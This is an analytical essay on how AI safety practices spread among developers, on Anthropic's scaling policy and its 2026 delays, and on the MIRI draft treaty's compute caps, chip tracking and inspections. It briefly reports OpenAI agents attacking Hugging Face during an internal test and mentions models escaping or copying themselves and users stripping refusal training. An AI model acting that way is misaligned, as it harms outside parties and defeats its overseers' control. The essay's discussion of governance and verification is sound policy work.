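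If the leader shared a method that extended any developer's range by 15 levels, the competitor could handle level 65 and its present systems would be safe. But if it then advanced to level 70 to catch up with the leader, it would be in danger again. The competitor also needs good tests, because without them it might believe the method had added 25 levels when it had added 15.

### Publishing the method

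Only the inventor has to decide to publish a safety method. The inventor pays for the research and gives up any advantage from keeping the method secret. Anyone can then use it, paying only to run it. Publication doesn't reach developers who don't want the method or who lack the staff or equipment to apply it.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 partly in the hope that other companies would copy it. The policy's "if-then" commitments required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, such as helping people make biological weapons. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies had added filters against biological weapons that resembled Anthropic's.

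Hiring seems to have carried some practices from one company to another. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at length on how this works. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This is much like the informal pressure Christiano expected, although the evidence comes from the company that benefits. The blogger also suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

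Anthropic says the safeguards it activated in May 2025 came at a reasonable cost. These were largely classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. But Anthropic also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Publication has therefore spread frameworks and filters, but it cannot spread protection that nobody has achieved. This fits Christiano's argument, though other companies may have acted for other reasons, such as expecting regulation.

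### Selling it

A safety method that is expensive to develop can still be cheap to adopt if one firm develops it and sells it to many others. The seller has to invest first, and each buyer pays a fee and comes to depend on the seller. Developers won't buy the method if they can't afford it, don't trust the seller with their secrets, or see no need for it.

One way to sell a safety method is to sell access to a model that already uses it. Anthropic says that KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, is making Claude available to more than 276,000 employees. Anthropic keeps control of the model's parameters and classifiers, so an employee can't simply remove the protection. Sales like this protect customers and reduce the demand for less safe models. But KPMG wasn't going to build AGI, and selling to companies like it doesn't change how a rival laboratory trains its own models.

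Turchin and colleagues also discuss selling safety to other developers as a service. One faulty test environment from the contractor Irregular exposed four leading companies, which shows both how far such a service can reach and its drawback.

### Why Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Stopping training until a developer understands its latest model is a safety measure but not a product, and it gives competitors time to overtake that developer. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic nevertheless committed to pause in earlier versions of its policy if it could not provide the safeguards it had defined for each level of capability.

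Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

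The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly meaning AI that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
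| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table does not commit Anthropic to a delay when a less careful competitor is close behind. Yet a pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in that situation, and competition is most likely to make developers cut corners then. The policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to the company.

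Anthropic is right about the direct effect, since making one of a hundred equally risky developers safe barely changes the overall chance of survival. But one developer's promise can also help others make promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. If competitors now doubt one another's promises, an agreement among them will need more inspection than before.

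### Agreement between companies

An industry agreement spreads the burden of safety among its members, so that a company loses less by being careful. Every important competitor has to join, and each needs a way to check that the others are complying. The agreement doesn't cover developers who don't sign it. If a single holdout is enough to make the members resume racing, the agreement is a unanimous strategy in Yudkowsky's sense, even though only a few companies are involved.

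By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wanted the industry to slow down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps that widen from one company to the world:

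1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. The other steps are harder. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, and he expected an understanding with authoritarian states to be harder still.

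Even giving evaluators access has been harder than the companies expected. In the commentary on Amodei's later essay, thezvi writes that laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised. Companies have trade secrets to protect, even when they have nothing embarrassing to hide. Access matters for the rest of the plan because companies can't safely rely on a common speed limit if nobody can look inside each company to check that it complies.

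Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call to slow down. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model prevents strangers from misusing it, but accidents can still happen inside the company, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The political scientist Karpf had already questioned this kind of arrangement in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), after Amodei's September essay. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubted that the companies should be allowed to police themselves, especially as Anthropic was then winning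 the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei, too, soon asked for more than the accord.

### The delay of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic was taking several measures on its own. The company postponed pretraining of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that it wanted to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

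Anthropic also held back the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei said these setbacks had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So the company bore some cost for safety without waiting for its rivals, which the table of commitments did not require. The size of that cost is hard to judge from outside. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Anthropic released updated Fable and Mythos models on 9 November and listed its shares ten days later. Its share price rose by about 7% on the day of the essay, but this is poor evidence that safety costs nothing, because index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

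The same post describes a better example. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead. If he is right, a company can accept such a delay while it is ahead. A laboratory already behind its competitors has no lead to give up, though in Carlsmith's terms it may have the narrowest safety range.

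A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Both companies thus agreed that AI development needs limits, but Anthropic wanted waiting periods between generations of models, and competitors who want to cooperate still have to choose one rule.

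### Making it law

A law can require every developer in a country to adopt a safety method, so that none gains an advantage by refusing. Legislators have to pass the law, and a regulator needs expert staff and money to enforce it. Developers pay for compliance, though careful ones may welcome a rule that binds their competitors. The law doesn't bind developers outside its jurisdiction, and it can be years out of date by the time it takes effect.

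Amodei now wants a US federal law built on five principles. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. The government or approved outsiders would test models and audit companies. Independent evaluators would have access similar to that of employees. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. Authorities could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards were too weak for its capabilities. States could go further in most areas, and companies that complied could still be sued for negligence.

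Existing laws are weaker than this in most respects. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic counts these laws among the successes of its own policy because they made a voluntary practice mandatory. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which would have little influence on a company that investors value at more than a trillion dollars.

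Publishing a framework is also easier than following a good one. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and worries that companies could satisfy any reporting rule with a document written for the regulator. He wants someone to have the power to judge whether a report is good enough.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, and places extra duties on the most powerful ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test these models, require a company to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe,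 but not to a foreign laboratory that uses its model only internally.

A fine deters a company from skipping a safety measure only if the expected fine exceeds the measure's cost. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $50 billion, so that the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. If it sees a one-in-five chance of paying that, the expected fine is $300 million, and skipping a $1 billion safety measure would still save it money. Losing the European market would be a much stronger threat. However, an order to leave the market would not stop a model that has already escaped or copied itself elsewhere.

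A national law can also make a country's own developers less competitive with foreign ones. Amodei worries about this with China, so he combines his call for a slowdown with limits on chip exports and better protection against theft. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. The further behind foreign developers are, the more a country can burden its own developers with safety rules before the foreign ones catch up.

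### Capability travels without its safeguards

While safety methods spread through these slow routes, capabilities spread without the safeguards. The simplest way this happens is that a developer publishes a model's weights, or trained parameters. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without the developer's classifiers and monitoring. Users can also remove the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the developer can't recall the copies.

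Developers can try to make the safeguards last by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Teaching a model to refuse questions about a subject may leave the knowledge in place for a user to unlock, which can't happen if the model never learned it. But someone could teach the model the missing material later or include it in each prompt. Leaving material out also works better for hazardous facts than for general abilities. Finding flaws in software, for instance, takes much the same skills as writing good software, so a developer can hardly remove one ability and keep the other.

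Theft has a similar result, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets its capability but not the classifiers, which stay on the owner's servers. Anthropic therefore treats security as part of safety and recommends stricter protection for more dangerous models. It says that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as enemies when securing their models. Good coordination would thus reduce the burden of safety, and a smaller burden makes coordination easier. Competitors can also train their own models on a better model's answers without stealing its weights, a technique called distillation.

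Finally, other developers can catch up through their own work. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. Through the access effect, more groups can afford to train a model that performs at a given level. Through the performance effect, each group, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* (Heim and Pilz) concludes that lower costs help large investors keep their lead even as existing capabilities spread.

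Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls to a third each year. A model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $12 million in four years, so many more groups could build one. But a company still spending $1 billion could then buy the equivalent of 81 such training runs. That company would usually discover a dangerous capability first, which would give it a chance to warn others and prepare defences before the capability becomes widely available.

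In a brief, MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) expects this lead to matter less over time. It argues that each extra dollar of computing brings a smaller improvement, so cheaper models will approach the performance of the best ones. For example, if the leader makes errors on 10% of tasks and a poorer competitor on 20%, and both halve their error rates, the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to five, even if the ratio of their spending stays the same. The two arguments are compatible, because a company can keep its lead in spending while losing much of its lead in performance. However, a small gap on a test may not mean a small gap in danger, because an AI that makes half as many errors may complete a long attack at which the other would fail.

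The important number for safety policy is the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in a model anyone can download. If the lag is six months, a safeguard that only the closed developers adopt protects the world against a given capability for six months, during which defenders can repair software or prepare for new weapons. Delaying the closed model's release by six weeks would give defenders another six weeks if the open developers depend on copying the leaders. If the open developers advance independently, their model arrives on the same date as before, and the delay only shortens the lag.

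## Preventing dangerous AI by international agreement

National laws don't reach foreign developers, so some researchers want states to agree on limits that apply everywhere. Four members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the danger from superintelligence, drafted an unusually detailed treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles, with reasons given for each. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The researchers believe the plan would have worked technically in 2025, but they admit that the political will was lacking and describe their numbers as guesses.

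### What the MIRI draft bans

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a model will be that capable, so Scher and colleagues limit the computation that goes into it. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft |
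|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run beforehand and shows its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing; only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a finished model | Banned |

The main cap is below the amount of compute developers were already using to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, but the lower cap of 10²³ would stop them from improving the models much through further training. Scher and colleagues chose low caps because no one knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because better methods keep getting more out of the same compute. They point out that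 the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below existing levels, forcing the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

A technical body set up by the coalition could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety tests. If delay would be dangerous, the body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's Executive Council approved it. At first, the council would have only two members, the United States and China.

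### Counting the chips

A cap on training works only if developers cannot train in secret, so Scher and colleagues want to know where nearly all the world's AI chips are. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a facility that the state has declared and inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them to run existing models, although some would have to move small clusters into larger data centres.

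The figure of 16 follows from the training caps. The table assumes the chips run at half their top speed for 8-bit numbers, a fast, low-precision format.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Planned date for registering all such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

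The dates in the last column come from an appendix and conflict with the draft treaty. Article V gives each state 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit, but according to the appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips would take until the second year. A hidden cluster of 99 chips could reach the banned level in about four months and do so several times before that search ended. The treaty would thus start with a known gap for small clusters, which is tolerable only as long as runs of 10²⁴ FLOP remain harmless.

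After declaring its clusters, a state would have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales between members would normally be allowed, but the sale of chip-making machines would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, because a state could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

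### Limits on research

AI also improves when researchers find ways to train a better model with the same compute, and Scher and colleagues want to stop that as well. Their draft restricts research on stronger or more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. The technical body would decide which restricted research may continue under supervision and which must stop. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not make AI more capable in general.

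States would check this mainly by tracking AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, a few hundred of whom are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview them, follow where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. This should reveal a large secret programme, since many researchers would have to leave their known jobs to join it. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without anyone noticing.

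### Inspectors and outsiders

A state that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site. The inspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours, and it would face at most 20 such inspections a year. However, each challenge inspection would need the unanimous consent of the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The council would also need unanimity to decide whether a state had broken the agreement.

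This weakens the inspections where they matter most, since these two states have the most advanced AI developers. The draft partly makes up for it by letting each power check the other independently, using satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence. Members would promise not to interfere with this monitoring. They would also protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum.

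States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them. They could still rent computing power in member states, under supervision, though the coalition might end that too. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip factories or make them permanently unusable. If export controls and sanctions failed to stop a dangerous project, the draft permits sabotage and military action as a last resort.

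Scher and colleagues think an agreement must include more than a few countries, because a smaller one would only delay dangerous AI. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

### Two other proposals

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a similar treaty in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). The United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories would negotiate it and found an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. States would agree on a compute limit and write it into national law, and the agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved. Countries that joined would get technical help, while export controls would restrict other countries' access to advanced hardware.

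The main practical difference is how the agency would learn what the chips are doing. In Aguirre's plan, the hardware reports its use directly to the agency, which oversees both the training and the running of AI. Scher and colleagues like this idea but don't think anyone can rely on it yet. They cite an estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, so their plan starts with human inspectors in the data centres.

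Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a treaty in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then work with other countries towards an international ban with inspections. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside the treaty who tried to build it. His essay names no compute cap. A ban on superintelligence is easier to explain to voters than a compute cap, but inspectors cannot enforce it until negotiators define it in terms that can be measured before the system exists, as the MIRI draft does.

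Miotti also compares the task with controlling nuclear weapons, noting that nobody has detonated one in a conflict since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the world has survived exceptions to nuclear non-proliferation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired the bomb without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. If a single superintelligence can destroy humanity, a treaty against it would fail at the first exception.

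### Hardware is scarce, but software is easy to copy

All three plans depend on a supply chain with very few companies. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns onto these chips. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. China's growing chip industry could make the supply chain less concentrated, but nobody could build a second one quickly or without being noticed.

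In 2019 Turchin and colleagues also looked for a scarce input that states could control. They considered electricity, programmers, internet access and knowledge, and judged chip factories the rarest, with about 200 in the world. Closing them would stop new computers from being made, with severe economic effects. They doubted that this would be enough, because the computers needed for AGI might already exist. The MIRI draft addresses both problems by covering only the factories that make AI chips, a much smaller group, and by including the chips that people already own.

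Large data centres are also hard to hide. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use 7 megawatts before cooling and need a building and a power supply that are visible to satellites. A hundred chips draw 70 kilowatts, and sixteen draw 11, about as much as a powerful home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues consider clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

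Software leaves none of these physical traces. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy in hours, and an idea for a better algorithm can be emailed. Inspectors can tell that a data centre is running a model rather than training one, partly because training needs much faster connections between chips, but it is harder to tell whether the model is doing something dangerous. In 2025 Scher and colleagues could set this problem aside because existing models did not seem capable enough to help much with building a superintelligence. By September 2026, as Amodei warned, AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. If that continues, inspectors will have to check how people use existing models, which is more intrusive and may not be possible.

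### What each method of checking can miss

Scher and colleagues combine about a dozen ways of finding chips and checking their use, since none works for every kind of cheating.

| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | Owners declare their clusters | Owners who lie |
| Sales records | Inspectors trace chips from makers to buyers | Smuggled and resold chips |
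| Satellites and aircraft | Images show buildings, substations and waste heat | Most clusters well below 10,000 chips |
| Power monitoring | Unusual electricity use leads to a visit | Clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer |
| Inspections | Inspectors enter a site and look for chips | Sites that nobody suspects |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff, builders and suppliers report violations | Small teams chosen for their discretion |
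| Tracking through chip software | An update makes a chip report its location | Owners who refuse the update; states able to break the chip's security |
| Re-running declared work | Inspectors repeat a computation to see if the owner described it correctly | Work on undeclared chips |

Several of these methods work better together. A secret data centre could look like an aluminium smelter in a power company's records, but an inspector who visited the site would see the difference. A government that wanted to hide 10,000 chips would have to avoid detection by satellite and also deceive the chip-makers' accountants and its own electricians.

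Small clusters are a more serious problem because so many chips are already missing from the records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the true number is 100,000 and inspectors find 99% of them, the remaining 1,000 chips, gathered in one place, could pass the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. The draft therefore calls for tracking old chips as well as new ones. Although new chips will soon outnumber old ones, the risk depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, however small their share of the total.

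### How long a compute cap holds

A fixed cap on training compute would not stay safe forever, even with perfect inspections. The 2026 conference version of Scher and colleagues' paper uses a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. An amount of compute that produces only harmless models today could therefore produce a dangerous one later.

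Suppose a dangerous model would need 10²⁶ FLOP today, 100 times the cap. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the required compute falls to the cap after t years, where gᵗ = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln g. The first line below uses the historical trend. The faster rates only illustrate what might happen if, for example, AI systems did much of the research.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the cap permits a dangerous run | Time gained by making the cap ten times lower |
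|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 7 months |

Lowering the cap, as Aguirre proposes, gains only limited time. Each tenfold cut adds the same delay, and after a few cuts the cap would apply to clusters too small to find. At the historical rate, the 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored would be as useful after three years as 432 are today. Inspectors would then have to look for anyone with a single H100 to maintain the same protection. Scher and colleagues doubt that states could monitor ordinary people's computers and think it would be wrong to try.

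Progress also comes in jumps. Researchers estimated in 2024 that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would shorten the 4.2 years in the table by almost two years, perhaps without warning. A different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start, in which case the cap would give little protection.

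The plan bans research because of these figures, though the ban is its least popular part and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it themselves. If the ban reduced the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, the gap would take 11 years to close. The cap would hold for 20 years only if efficiency grew by no more than 26% a year.

A ban on research would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat. The historical trend comes from a period when thousands of well-funded researchers tested new methods in ever larger experiments and often published the results. A ban would take away most of the money and the open exchange, and the cap would rule out the largest experiments. Inspectors could also check permitted runs against the approved list of methods, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest forbidden research. Still, nobody has tried to suppress a field this large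 whose basic methods are already public, so the size of the effect is a guess. On these numbers, a halt of a few years looks possible, but a halt of several decades would need either a nearly complete stop to algorithmic progress or repeated cuts to the cap.

### Cheats, lost benefits and a jump at the end

In 2019, Turchin and colleagues rejected a ban as "unfeasible under current conditions" and thought it would probably help only bad actors. They considered giving up AI either improbable or achievable only through unethical or risky acts, such as destroying laboratories. They believed a ban would need a powerful global government, or a United Nations agency with enough force to amount to one.

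The MIRI draft offers a partial answer by relying on two powerful states to bring in the rest and using a supply chain that those states and their allies largely control. Turchin and colleagues had already suggested that laws in the most developed countries might act as a proxy for a global ban. Their doubt about political conditions still stands, since Scher and colleagues agree that neither great power was worried enough in 2025 to halt AI development, although they expect this to change once leaders understand the danger.

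The objection about bad actors deserves more weight. Once honest developers stop, a cheat can overtake them even by working slowly. The reply is that a cheat would need thousands of chips and many skilled people, and that inspectors would probably notice both. But over a long halt, even a small risk of missing a secret project may add up to an unacceptable one. If there were a 1% chance each year that such a project succeeded, the chance of at least one success in 20 years would be 18%. That is higher than the 10% risk of extinction from AI that Scher and colleagues use to justify the agreement, although a secret superintelligence would not necessarily kill everyone. They accept that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a covert project and the risk of ending the halt.

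If chips pile up and secret or leaked research continues during a halt, developers could make years of progress within months of its end. The size of this jump depends on the same rate that determines how long the cap holds. After five years of threefold annual gains, a training run of any given size would match one 243 times as large at the start. With gains of 20% a year, it would match one 2.5 times as large. The MIRI draft therefore lets the Executive Council limit yearly chip production, and it restricts research on better chips. Lifting the caps in small steps would also help, if every state kept to them.

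A halt also harms people who would have benefited from better AI. A medicine that arrives ten years late cannot help patients who die in the meantime. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, along with losses for investors, the end of the American lead in AI and the danger that inspectors will leak secrets. They answer that existing models would stay in use and that specialised research could continue. But the largest benefits people hope for would come from the systems the draft forbids.

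AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the objection that slowing down is pointless because, for all the effort, everyone will probably just die a few years later. This would be right if the extra time did nothing to reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues want states to use a halt to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power, and would end it only under conditions such as a long record of success in alignment research. But a halt would also hinder some of that research, because researchers could not study the faults of more capable models without someone building them. People who expect alignment to come mainly from experiments on ever stronger systems will see less value in a pause than people who expect it to come from better theory or careful work on present models.

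The powers needed to enforce a halt could also outlast their purpose. *New report do we need global government to address AI risk* (2023), which criticizes global controls, recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar case for them in 1951. Russell predicted that human life, and perhaps all life on the planet, would end before the century did unless a single government held all the major weapons. He was wrong, and the paper argues that such a government would have created existential risks of its own. His failed prediction is a fair caution against treating world government as the safe choice, though it doesn't show that his warning was unreasonable.

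Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse the power to register chips and monitor researchers. They think the present course is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control it. Their draft agreement avoids creating a world government in name, but it gives two states a veto over AI. Smaller countries would have to accept rules they could not amend or block.

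### Where governments stand

Governments have so far agreed on principles and forums for discussion. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report written largely by Chinese institutions with a co-leader from Cambridge, lists what the United Nations has done. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on trustworthy AI and on helping poorer countries to use it, adopted a Global Digital Compact, and decided to set up an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. None of these steps restricts what anyone may train, but the panel could become useful for a treaty, because states are more likely to accept a limit if they first agree on the evidence.

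China has put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative, an action plan and a new World AI Cooperation Organization. According to the same report, its proposals address the risk of losing control of the technology and call for a balance between development and safety. The report supports a system centred on the United Nations and criticises some countries for using export controls to gain an advantage. This position fits poorly with the MIRI draft, under which the United States and China would govern together and use export controls against countries that did not join. China might still find the draft attractive, since members could buy AI chips freely under supervision.

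The American government has moved towards controlling particular models. In Persuasion, Miotti reports that after Anthropic held back Mythos, the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of new models before release. It later used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and from Fable 5, a scaled-back version. Support for a ban has also spread beyond researchers. In 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Susan Rice, a former security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have asked for binding limits.

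In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. They had already agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty in which the two governments would first make joint declarations and open secure lines between officials. They would then tell each other about their data centres and largest training runs, and only then negotiate caps and inspections. The incident channel is one of the early steps on this path, and sharing information about data centres would be the next real sign of progress.

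Governments may not go further until something frightens them. Turchin and colleagues thought that only a spectacular accident might make a ban possible, such as a computer virus that crashed hundreds of aircraft into nuclear power plants. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was far milder, and the White House accord that followed in September was voluntary. That month, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. Arms control has usually been slow even when the danger was plain. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991. If AI efficiency kept tripling every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost 20,000-fold during nine years of talks.

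## Enforcing limits by sabotage or force

The MIRI draft treats sabotage and military action as a last resort against a dangerous project. Some strategists expect great powers to attack one another's most dangerous AI projects with or without a treaty, and hope the threat of attack would stop anyone from starting such a project.

### From sanctions to the destruction of electronics

Sanctions and bans on chip sales are the mildest measures. When the International Atomic Energy Agency fails to stop a nuclear programme, other states can impose sanctions, as they did on Iran and North Korea, or invade, as in Iraq in 2003. Turchin and colleagues think an agency for AI would need similar backing but much tighter and faster controls. The precedents aren't encouraging, since North Korea kept building bombs under sanctions and the coalition that invaded Iraq never found the weapons it had gone to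 remove. A ban on selling AI chips to a state should hurt it more than general sanctions, because so few companies make them, but the state keeps the chips it already has.

Covert sabotage can slow a project without openly starting a war. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer virus that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's uranium programme. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a future virus could damage chip factories, shut down the internet or cut off electricity.

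Open attacks are more severe. A nuclear power acting alone could bomb research centres, computers and power stations, while conventional weapons would be slower and less likely to succeed. The most drastic option is to destroy electronics in general. The electromagnetic pulses from enough nuclear explosions high above the Earth could disable unshielded electronics around the world.

Turchin and colleagues reject destruction on this scale as impractical and morally unacceptable. They expect any success to be temporary, because survivors could rebuild industry and then AI. Although the pulses would not kill people directly, they could cause mass starvation, because fuel extraction, manufacturing and distribution all depend on electronics. The disorder might even end in human extinction. Bombing every AI laboratory would also require a superpower to bomb its own, which Turchin and colleagues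 consider extremely unlikely unless its leaders believed that an AI uprising had already begun. These objections are weaker against a limited strike on one data centre, which could delay a project without endangering the world's food supply.

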